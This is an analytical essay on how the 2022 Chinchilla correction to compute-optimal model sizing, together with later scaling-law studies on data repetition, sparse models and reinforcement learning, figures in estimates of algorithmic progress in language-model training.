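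Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller effect for learning-rate schedules. Across three common schedules, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by less than 5%. They note that some changes with little effect on compute, including schedules, still make training more stable. A count of operations per successful run does not capture this benefit, even though a failed run can waste a lot of compute.

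The gain from removing duplicated text is harder to measure, because loss depends on the text used to test the model. If a test passage also appears many times in the training data, removing the copies may raise the model's loss on that passage while improving its predictions for text it has never seen. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They estimate from other work that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, but they consider estimates of the gain from data too uncertain to include in their main total.

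Whether an improvement in data counts as an algorithmic advance also depends on whether the method was new at the time. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, was already free of duplicates, so a developer who removes duplicates from a new collection today is applying an old discovery. But newer collections such as UltraFineWeb also use a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. The classifier is a new tool, and there is a reasonable case that it moved the frontier.

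### Which definition to use

The outcome definition works best for explaining why models improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold drop. The post roughly attributes 6-fold of this to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to better use of the hardware and 8-fold to better data. These factors are guesses, but they have to multiply to 600, so leaving one out because it only corrected a mistake would leave part of the drop unexplained.

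The main danger in such an account is double counting. In another example from the post, a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, problems connecting them cut utilization to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The extra chips explain the whole increase in compute, since utilization is the same as before, so an account that includes them should not also count the engineers' fix as a 1.5-fold software gain.

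For judging how productive researchers are, the knowledge definition is the better guide to what to count. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments were research effort, so an analyst who counts that effort should also count the result, even though it introduced no new component. The rise in training compute from overtraining, by contrast, mostly reflects demand for cheap inference and is weak evidence of how good researchers are at making discoveries.

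Compute is the obvious unit for measuring the correction's gain, but the scale has to stay fixed, because the gain over the 2020 rule grows with the budget even if nobody discovers anything more. The choice of older method for comparison also affects the measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a dense transformer stays at twofold.

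The starting date matters for the same reason. A record that begins with GPT-3 includes the recovery from the 2020 mistake but not the mistake itself, so it makes the period's researchers look better than they were.

A forecast of progress with compute fixed should use the frontier definition, because a developer who already uses the best split cannot gain from the correction again. Sanderson and colleagues offer another way to sort advances for such a forecast, by whether their benefits depend on compute. In their experiments with small models at two scales, the advances they class as compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The advances they class as compute-dependent made the smallest models worse, but this disadvantage disappeared as the models grew. The Chinchilla correction doesn't clearly belong to either class, because whether its gain grows with compute depends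 on how the developer had been choosing the split. The forecast therefore depends on how far the developer is from the best split for its budget.

Forecasters should still account for catch-up. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than gains that depend on scale. Some of that improvement may have come from cleaning and selecting text that developers already had. A forecast that holds compute fixed therefore needs estimates of both how far current recipes are from the frontier and how fast the frontier is moving.

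## Whether recipe corrections are a stock that runs out

How much developers can still gain by correcting their recipes depends on how many settings are wrong today and whether the correct ones will stay correct as models, data and hardware change.

### The depletion argument

The argument that these gains run out has three premises:

1. Correcting a setting cannot save more compute than the error was wasting.
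2. Once researchers know the best value of a setting, the remaining error is close to zero.
3. Other recipe settings behave the same way.

If all three hold, every correction leaves fewer mistakes to find, and anyone who extrapolates from past corrections will expect too much.

The remaining gain also shrinks quickly as model size approaches the optimum. By the corrected loss formula, using a model four times too large nearly doubles the compute needed, but using one 25% too large wastes only about 2%, so even a rough correction captures nearly all of the gain.

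Tadepalli makes the milder claim that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, including the Chinchilla correction, and that each further one takes more effort than the last. In Tadepalli's model, there are always more improvements to find.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims expertise, argues that developers have always kept the transformer's settings close to optimal, except for the mistake they corrected in 2022. The post also argues that engineering optimizations have limits, since no chip can run at more than 100% utilization. The author guesses that, for a fixed setup, such work might give a 20-fold gain over a careless first implementation, but only about threefold once the easiest fixes have been made.

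The exception is a problem for this account. The 2020 rule looked optimal to the people who used it, so a review of training settings in 2021 would probably have found nothing wrong with model size either. The absence of known errors is therefore only weak evidence that few remain.

The first premise is sound as long as the network, data, hardware and goal stay fixed. Some combination of settings is then best, and reaching it saves a finite amount of compute. The other two premises are more doubtful.

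### Whether researchers know the best ratio

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the standard loss formula gives the wrong ratio of tokens to parameters, by up to 100-fold at frontier budgets. They object to the way it adds the size penalty and the data penalty. If the two simply add, an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Their formula raises the sum to a power:

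L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, a larger model benefits more from extra text.

Videau and colleagues at Meta fitted both formulas to two sets of training runs: Farseer, a released collection of 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and SK-Grid, 134 runs of their own. The best value of k was 0.41 for Farseer and 0.31 for SK-Grid. They also estimated the slopes of the Farseer loss surface from neighboring runs, without assuming either formula, and again found that model size and data interact. When they fitted the formulas to the Farseer runs that used less compute and predicted the losses of the 112 that used the most, the average error was 0.6% for the new formula and 2.3% for the additive one.

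Both formulas give the same expression for the best ratio:

D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

The exponent k doesn't directly affect the optimal split, because raising a sum to a power doesn't change which split minimizes it. But letting k vary changes the other fitted constants, and therefore the ratio. For Farseer, the ratio rises slowly with compute under the additive fit but falls under the new fit, as it does in the direct slope estimates.

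At 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new formula and the direct estimates recommend 20 to 40, a difference of just over tenfold. At the reported exponents, the difference would reach 100-fold only with several million times more compute. Even the tenfold figure is a long extrapolation. Videau and colleagues describe it as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but none of the Farseer runs they list can have used more than about 7 × 10^22 operations, so the extrapolation is roughly 300-fold in compute.

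If the new formula is right, its constants also determine how much compute the error wastes. The best ratio at this budget is about 34 tokens per parameter. A developer who used 380 instead would train a model 3.3 times too small, raise the reducible loss by about 4% and use 1.6 times as much compute as necessary. With a full 100-fold error in the ratio, the developer would use about five times as much compute as necessary.

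But only a developer who fitted the additive formula to data like Farseer's and trusted it at this scale would make the 1.6-fold mistake. One who kept to 20 tokens per parameter would waste at most about 4%, given the range of 20 to 40. The result also varies between datasets. For SK-Grid, the new formula's best ratio rises with compute instead of falling. For Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs, k is about 0.77 and the new formula predicts little better than the old one. Videau and colleagues say that badly tuned learning rates or batch sizes can change how strongly model size and data seem to interact, so some of the variation may come from the training recipes.

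The second premise is too strong, because researchers disagree about whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute. However, the compute wasted because of this disagreement is probably less than the twofold waste in Gopher's training.

### Scarce text

The third premise assumes that the list of recipe settings is fixed, but changing conditions add new settings. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. A developer who runs short of text has to train on the same text several times, and must choose between a larger model and more passes through the text, called epochs. The Chinchilla rule doesn't cover this choice, because it assumes that all the text is new.

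Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied the problem with more than 400 training runs. They found that up to four epochs did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. They treated repeated text as new text at a discount. If a developer has U unique tokens and trains for m extra epochs, the text is worth about

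U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−m/15)))

new tokens. The first few repeats count almost fully, but the total never exceeds 16 times U. In their fit, extra parameters lost value faster than extra epochs, so they recommended smaller models trained for more epochs. At 9.3 × 10^21 operations with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommended reached a lower loss.

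Three years later, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, gave the opposite advice. In the 2023 formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, whereas real models eventually overfit. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff and colleagues had left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit. Lovelace and colleagues instead kept the Chinchilla formula and added a penalty for repetition, which in its simplest form is

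P × m × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty is worst for large models with little text, and it rises with every epoch. Beyond a certain budget, the best use of more compute is a larger model trained for fewer epochs.

They then trained the model that each rule recommended. These are the results with 500 million unique tokens, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

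| Compute | Rule | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 10^19 | Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 10^19 | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

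Even the 2023 formula recommends larger models than the Chinchilla rule here, though it originally recommended smaller ones. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to a methodological choice in the earlier analysis.

Under both older rules, doubling the compute made the model worse. The new rule did better with 10^19 operations than either of them did with twice as many, so it saves more than half the compute at the larger budget. If an old rule's loss keeps rising with compute, no budget is large enough for it to match the new rule, so a precise compute-equivalent gain may not exist. These are small models, though, trained on far less text than any frontier developer has.

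Scarce text also changes the best value of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so limits overfitting. Developers commonly use 0.1, taken from GPT-3's recipe. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that the largest needed weight decay more than 30 times higher. With the standard recipe, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Once they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together, performance kept improving with model size. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the tuning and averaging combined. The saving is in text, and the estimate assumes unlimited compute.

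This result counts against the idea that developers have always kept their settings close to optimal. But a weight decay of 0.1 may have been a good value until developers began to train on the same text more than once. Correcting one setting can also change the best value of another. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting constant by about 70%, so extra epochs cause less overfitting.

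Researchers still disagree about how many epochs are best. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated text loses value as models grow and as the amount of unique text per parameter rises. Their fitted formula gives four epochs as the best number only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer for larger models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run directly with runs on new text and found that the value of repeated text rises with the number of training tokens per parameter.

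Chai and Xiong's results can explain some of the conflicting advice. In their runs, the harm from repetition depended almost entirely on z = m × N/U, the same combination as in the penalty above, and raised the loss by about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, four epochs give a z of 0.6 and add 0.012 to the loss, while eight epochs give a z of 2.8 and add 0.061. If the amount of unique text is fixed, a larger model has a higher z and should train for fewer epochs. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows along with the model, the best number hardly changes. Earlier studies held different quantities fixed, so they reported different trends.

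### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts (sparse) models need a different split between model size and data. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group and estimated that, at 10^22 operations, a dense model needs over 7 times as much compute as a well-designed sparse model to perform equally well. This compute-equivalent gain grows with compute. As a check, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, and the two performed about equally well.

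Most of that gain comes from the new architecture, and much less comes from changing how compute is split between model size and training text. At 10^22 operations, Tian and colleagues' fits imply that the best sparse model uses 1.8 times less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.8 times more text. If errors in the split waste as much compute as they do under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer who kept the dense split for a sparse model would waste only about 13% of their compute.

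Sparse models also have settings that dense models lack, such as how compute is divided between attention and the experts, the parts that switch on and off. In the experiments in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the best share for the experts rose steadily with training compute, so a value copied from a small model would be wrong for a large one.

Another setting is the fraction of parameters that stay inactive. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found no best value when they counted only operations, because predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their range, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. But very sparse models run less efficiently on real hardware, partly because chips spend more time exchanging data. For a cluster of four servers running for five days, the best choice was a less sparse model,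 with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than at maximum sparsity. On the corrected Chinchilla curve for dense models, reducing loss by that much would take very roughly 1.5 times the compute. Few developers would choose maximum sparsity, so the practical saving is probably smaller. The best value also depends on the cluster, so developers have to find it again when their hardware changes.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

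Developers now also have to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where experiments are cheap and a program can check every answer. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted this formula for the puzzle score:

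score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, D) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss raises the score at any C_RL. More pretraining text makes the score rise faster as C_RL grows.

They used the formula to search for the best recipe at each total budget. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20%, at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model was best, to 28%, where a 680-million-parameter model was best. The amount of pretraining text stayed close to what the Chinchilla rule gives for the rest of the budget, so the 2022 correction still applied to the pretraining part.

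Shen and colleagues do not report how much compute a wrong split between pretraining and reinforcement learning would waste. The best split depends on the goal. More reinforcement learning kept raising the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. For larger models, however, it barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often helped more. Shen and colleagues found a similar relationship between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but they did not use that model to find the best split.

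### Pools of improvements that open with compute

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms describe how larger training runs could add to the stock of useful improvements. If improvements are worth the same at every scale, researchers draw on a single stock, and larger runs add nothing to it. But if many improvements are worth more at larger scale, each range of compute has its own stock. Those improvements start to matter when the largest runs reach that range, and researchers gradually exhaust them as more labs can afford runs of that size.

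More compute also makes these improvements easier to recognize. A new method that is only slightly better at small scale can lose to a well-tuned older one, but at large scale even a poor version of it may win clearly. Forethought gives the example of a world that had not discovered the transformer by 2026, where even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM.

The Chinchilla correction partly fits this picture. The mistake it fixed wasted more compute in larger runs, which made it easier to notice as runs grew. But large runs weren't necessary to find it, since Porian and colleagues later recovered the right exponent with small models.

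Reinforcement learning may be a better example. It works poorly on very weak models because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought thinks the method probably becomes more valuable with scale but finds the evidence inconclusive. Other improvements may lose their value as compute grows. Forethought cites evidence that filtering training data helps when compute is limited, but that using unfiltered data is best when there is enough compute.

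Forethought argues that this view could support a forecast of either slower or faster progress with compute held fixed. Progress may be slower because some of the past gains depended on growing compute. It may instead be faster because past pools of improvements may be a poor guide to later ones. If training runs first grew to 10^32 operations, a software intelligence explosion at that scale might draw on many improvements that are unavailable at 10^27.

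The first argument lowers the best estimate of progress on fixed compute, while the second mainly makes that estimate less certain, because it gives no reason to expect the next pool to be larger than the last. Greater uncertainty makes an explosion seem more likely to someone who thought it improbable and less likely to someone who was confident of it. Forethought leans towards larger pools at larger scale, partly because the human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain and can do much that other primates' brains cannot. That analogy is loose, and Forethought treats the question as open.

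### Three kinds of stock and how to tell them apart

Recipe corrections could come from a finite stock, from one that new methods refill, or from one that only more compute refills. All three shrink if compute and methods both stay the same, but they respond differently when one of these changes:

| Kind of stock | Possible example | New methods, same compute | More compute, same methods |
|---|---|---|---|
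| Finite | Ratio of tokens to parameters in a dense model that sees each text once | No new corrections | No new corrections |
| Refilled by new methods | Split between model size and data in sparse models | New corrections | No new corrections |
| Refilled only by more compute | Number of epochs when compute outgrows the supply of text | No new corrections | New corrections |

Some settings belong to more than one kind. The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning became a problem because of a new method, but the best split also changes with compute.

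More compute can refill the stock of possible improvements, as it does for chip utilization. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists utilization of 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Larger clusters lose more time to communication, so engineers have to keep finding improvements just to hold utilization at about the same level.

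In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays fixed, so corrections that depend on more compute would run out. But automated researchers could keep inventing new methods, which would bring new settings to correct. How much these corrections would add is uncertain. In the sparse-model case, correcting the split gave a gain of about 13%, while the method itself gave a sevenfold gain.

Researchers could test whether recipe corrections run out by retuning a recipe at several compute budgets. At each budget, they would start with settings extrapolated from smaller runs, search for better ones, and record the compute-equivalent gain. They would repeat the search every year with about the same effort, once with the original components and once with newer ones.

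If the stock of corrections is finite, the gains from searching should shrink at every compute budget, even when the components change. If new methods add to the stock, gains should reappear at the same budget after the components change. If only more compute adds to it, gains should continue at budgets nobody has searched before but run out at older ones. It is important to start from the predicted settings, because a best value that follows a known trend needs no new discovery, and to keep search effort constant, because a lack of corrections may only mean that nobody looked.

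The nanoGPT speedrun comes close to the fixed-budget part of this test. Since May 2024, competitors have tried to minimize the time needed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a set loss on a set dataset. According to an analysis by another commenter on the post, each doubling of the number of records at first cut the training time by about 43%, and later by about 31%. The shrinking gains suggest depletion, although competitors kept adding new methods, including a new optimizer and a faster form of attention. The contest does not separate the effects of those methods from the effects of better settings, and a model this small cannot show whether more compute would make new corrections possible.

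## How the correction enters measured rates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years. The 2022 correction, which improved how compute is split between parameters and training text, counts as progress when they compare models with the same total compute. It has no effect when they compare models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of text, because the split is then the same too.

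### Separate terms for parameters and text

Later studies usually compare their results with the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who collected test losses for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their main formula is the Chinchilla loss formula with two additions for the date:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference date. The constants p and q set how fast the two penalties shrink each year for a model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text. The formula omits the irreducible loss E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. Including E gave almost the same rate of progress.

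In the first version of the paper, the best estimates were a = 0.068, p = 0.004, b = 0.040 and q = 0.036. With these values, a year of progress is equivalent to having e^(p/a) ≈ 1.06 times as many parameters and e^(q/b) ≈ 2.5 times as much text. Effective compute therefore grows about 2.6-fold a year and doubles in just under nine months. Neither p nor q is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, but the combined rate is. The published estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

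Gopher and Chinchilla show why the correction should not affect this trend. The formula predicts each model's loss from its own N and D, so those inputs account for Chinchilla's gain from the better split. The date terms capture only improvements that N and D cannot explain.

The appendices mostly support this reading. Ho and colleagues estimated how long algorithmic progress takes to lower the loss as much as doubling compute does, assuming the best split between N and D both before and after the doubling. They got 8.6 months, and mistakes in the split cannot affect this figure. They also tried a formula that used total compute in place of N and D. It implied that efficiency doubled every one to five months, but its average squared error on models left out of the fit was 0.72, against about 0.05 for the main formula. They rejected it, partly because the ratio of parameters to text in their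 data varies by more than five orders of magnitude, and a formula based on compute alone treats all those ratios as equally good.

In another appendix, Ho and colleagues test whether progress came from changes in the exponents a and b over time, and find that this effect was negligible. One reason they give for the test is the change from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's. But the correction left these exponents unchanged, so the test could not have detected it.

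The time trend may still include some of the correction. The fitted exponents are far below the Chinchilla formula's, and Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates are too unreliable for choosing how to split compute between model size and training text. If the fit misjudges how much Chinchilla gained from its extra text, the error ends up in the date terms and could raise or lower the measured rate. The effect is probably small. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, and in that range, by the corrected loss formula, even a developer who followed the 2020 rule exactly would have used at most about 2.2 times the compute needed.

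### What "8 to 16 months" means

Ho and colleagues also say that the Chinchilla scaling laws account for the equivalent of 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. They got this figure by converting their separate estimate of the correction's gain, which they round to between twofold and fourfold, into time, not from the fitted trend. If efficiency doubles every 8 months, a twofold gain equals 8 months of progress and a fourfold gain equals 16.

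The lower end of their unrounded estimate, 1.75-fold, would equal about six and a half months of algorithmic progress. The corrected formula gives gains of 1.6-fold to 2-fold for GPT-3, PaLM and Gopher, which would equal between five and eight months.

The trend mostly leaves out the correction, so a rate that includes it would need to add the correction's gain, and subtracting these months from the trend would be a mistake. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, which is 14.4 doublings, or one every 7.5 months. An extra twofold gain would shorten the doubling time to 7.0 months, and an extra fourfold gain would shorten it to 6.6. Both changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in the trend.

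### Measures based on total compute

Other methods treat algorithmic progress as a residual, meaning whatever improvement is left after accounting for total training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this to the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. With Y now standing for the time horizon and A for algorithmic efficiency, the calculation is

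growth rate of A = (growth rate of Y)/(elasticity of Y with respect to C) − growth rate of C

The elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. The result is a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. A includes anything that improves a model without using more compute, such as a better split of compute between model size and training data. At 3.5-fold a year, a single twofold correction would account for about 9% of the total gain over six years, measured on a logarithmic scale.

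In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use a broader measure of performance, combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Their estimated rates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. They too compare capability with total compute, so a better split of that compute between model size and training data adds to the measured rate.

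The dates a study covers also affect whether the correction enters its results. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, to its total compute, developer and release period. Between the earliest and latest of three periods, progress shared by all developers was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The method would count a better split of compute between model size and training data as shared progress. But Hoffmann and colleagues had published the new rule for that split months before the data begin, so the 7.5 can include gains from the rule only for developers who were still adopting it.

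In principle, the simplest test is to compare the compute used by models from different years that reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues did this for two performance levels and found that the compute needed halved every 11.7 months for one and every 16.6 months for the other. These comparisons include any improvement in how compute is split between model size and training data, yet they give slower progress than the main formula. The slower rates don't rule out an effect from the correction, because few models match closely enough to compare and the result depends heavily on which level the researchers choose.

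### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gains from individual changes and multiplied them to see how much of the historical total they could explain. Their main experiments compared an LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. For each type of network, the team tuned the learning rate at several sizes and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so that no run would stop before its compute-optimal point. They then fitted a power law to the lowest losses reached at each level of compute, starting from 10^16 operations.

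They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget they use to represent 2023. At that budget, they estimate that an LSTM would need 3,360 times as much compute to match a model with all the improvements they counted:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
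| Newer components and mixture-of-experts models | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the correction's share of the total is ln 3.7/ln 3,360, or about 16%. The first version of the paper gave the total as 6,930, which some articles still quote.

The 3.7 is calculated rather than measured. It is M(C), the gain from abandoning the 2020 rule, evaluated at this budget. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers that both had a good split and found a gain of about 1,300 for the retro transformer. They then used M(C) to divide that gain into factors of 352 and 3.7.

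The total therefore doesn't depend on the size of the correction. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, M(C) at this budget is 2.4 instead of 3.7. The correction's share falls to 11%, the transformer's gain rises to about 540, and the total is still 3,360. In this reconstruction, the LSTM already has a good split of compute between model size and data, the first transformers have a bad one, and the Chinchilla rule restores the good one, so over the whole period the correction only cancels a loss that came with the 2020 rule.

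### How far to trust the reconstruction

The total gain depends mostly on the gap between two exponents, 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the predicted losses at 10^16 operations fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16-million-fold when they held the power-law coefficients fixed. The narrower range is more informative because varying the gap with fixed coefficients also changes the losses at scales where they had measurements. Across the narrower range, a 3.7-fold correction makes up 12% to 21% of the logarithm of the total gain.

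Small experiments are a weak basis for extrapolating this far. At 40 tokens per parameter, a transformer with 29 million parameters takes about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, so the 2023 budget is some 65,000 times larger. The fitted lines match the measured losses very closely, but over such a short range that this is little evidence the same lines continue. Better settings could also change how fast the gap between the two networks grows, although Gundlach and colleagues are somewhat reassured by Porian and colleagues' experiments, which found similar exponents for transformers.

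The correction adds another inconsistency, because M(C) assumes that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154) under the best split, as in the formula printed in 2022, but the transformers in these experiments improved only as C^(−0.093). The 3.7 and the 352 therefore come from different descriptions of how transformers scale, so the 16% share is only a rough figure.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimated efficiency gain of 3,360-fold with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold and find a 6.5-fold gap, which they think better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements might explain. But the larger estimate covers nine years and theirs covers eleven. At the annual rates they quote, 2.83-fold and 2.1-fold, the gap over eleven years would be about 27-fold. These explanations may not be needed, however. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, which argues that correcting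 for a link between model scale and measured efficiency could lower the historical estimate by about a factor of ten.

### Growth that comes from the choice of baseline

Suppose a developer adopts the Chinchilla rule and then changes nothing except compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. By the corrected loss formula, the measured gain depends on the baseline as follows:

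| Year | Compute | Gain over the 2020 rule | Gain over a fixed 1.44 tokens per parameter | Gain over the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 14.8 | 1.7 | 1 |

Efficiency seems to improve by about 56% a year when measured against the 2020 rule, although the developer discovers nothing after year 0. The correction is a one-off gain of a little under twofold if the baseline is PaLM's ratio of 1.44, and there is no progress if the baseline is the Chinchilla rule.

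All three measurements are correct, but the growth in the first does not help a developer who has already abandoned the 2020 rule. Gundlach and colleagues point out more generally that even if future gains over a fixed old method were certain to be exponential, this would not guarantee any improvement over current models.

The same problem affects trends over time. Because compute has risen almost every year, a formula that assumes constant gains can count improvement that came from scale as improvement over time. Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The revised paper has a smaller total,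 so these figures are out of date, but the difference between fixed and growing compute remains. The correction explains very little of the 155-fold gain, because the 2020 rule was only about 7% worse than the best split at 10^18 operations, even with the constants printed in 2022.

### Experiments that give every recipe its best split

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tested old and new methods directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly documented model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipe and text at compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks.

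At 10^19 operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold compute-equivalent gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. (This 3.7 has no connection with the 3.7 for the correction in Gundlach and colleagues' total.)

Patel and Han's measurements exclude the correction by design. For each combination of recipe and text, they tried several model sizes at every budget and used the one with the lowest loss. Their version of the GPT-2 recipe therefore has a good split between model size and training data, regardless of what OpenAI chose in 2019. The correction would have been too small to notice at their scale anyway. At 10^19 operations, the penalty for following the 2020 rule is less than 1% according to the corrected formula.

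This design helps separate the effects of architecture and data from those of mistakes in splitting compute between model size and training tokens, but it doesn't reproduce the progress that developers actually made. Explaining why a large model from 2023 was more efficient than GPT-3 requires adding the correction back, at its value for GPT-3's scale.

Even without the correction, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the two gains, which is about 44. When Patel and Han compared the oldest recipe and text with the newest of both, efficiency had improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because fixed effects for each recipe and each text collection together explain 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in scores need not multiply in compute, so the 15-fold figure is the better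 estimate of the combined gain.

Patel and Han's annual rate is well below Ho and colleagues' estimate of roughly threefold. Patel and Han suggest that some improvements matter only at larger scales or with longer passages of text, and that other benchmarks could give very different results. They also tuned few settings besides the learning rate. The gain from better data may shrink at larger scales, because a big model has more capacity to learn from mediocre text and needs far more text than strict filtering leaves.

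### Overtraining lowers one measure and raises another

Overtraining makes models more expensive to train but cheaper to run, so its effect on measured progress depends on which cost the researchers count:

| Method | Effect of the 2022 correction | Effect of more overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Separate terms for parameters and text (Ho and colleagues) | Little or none | Little or none |
| Total training compute (Mertens and colleagues) | Progress | Decline |
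| Best split for every recipe (Patel and Han) | None | None |
| Inference compute per token | Progress, if models become smaller | Progress |

Under the corrected formula, Llama 3 8B took 5.5 times as much training compute as its compute-optimal equivalent, but 4.2 times less inference compute per token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it needs less training *or* inference compute for the same performance. By that definition, each model is more efficient than the other, Llama 3 8B in inference and its compute-optimal equivalent in training.

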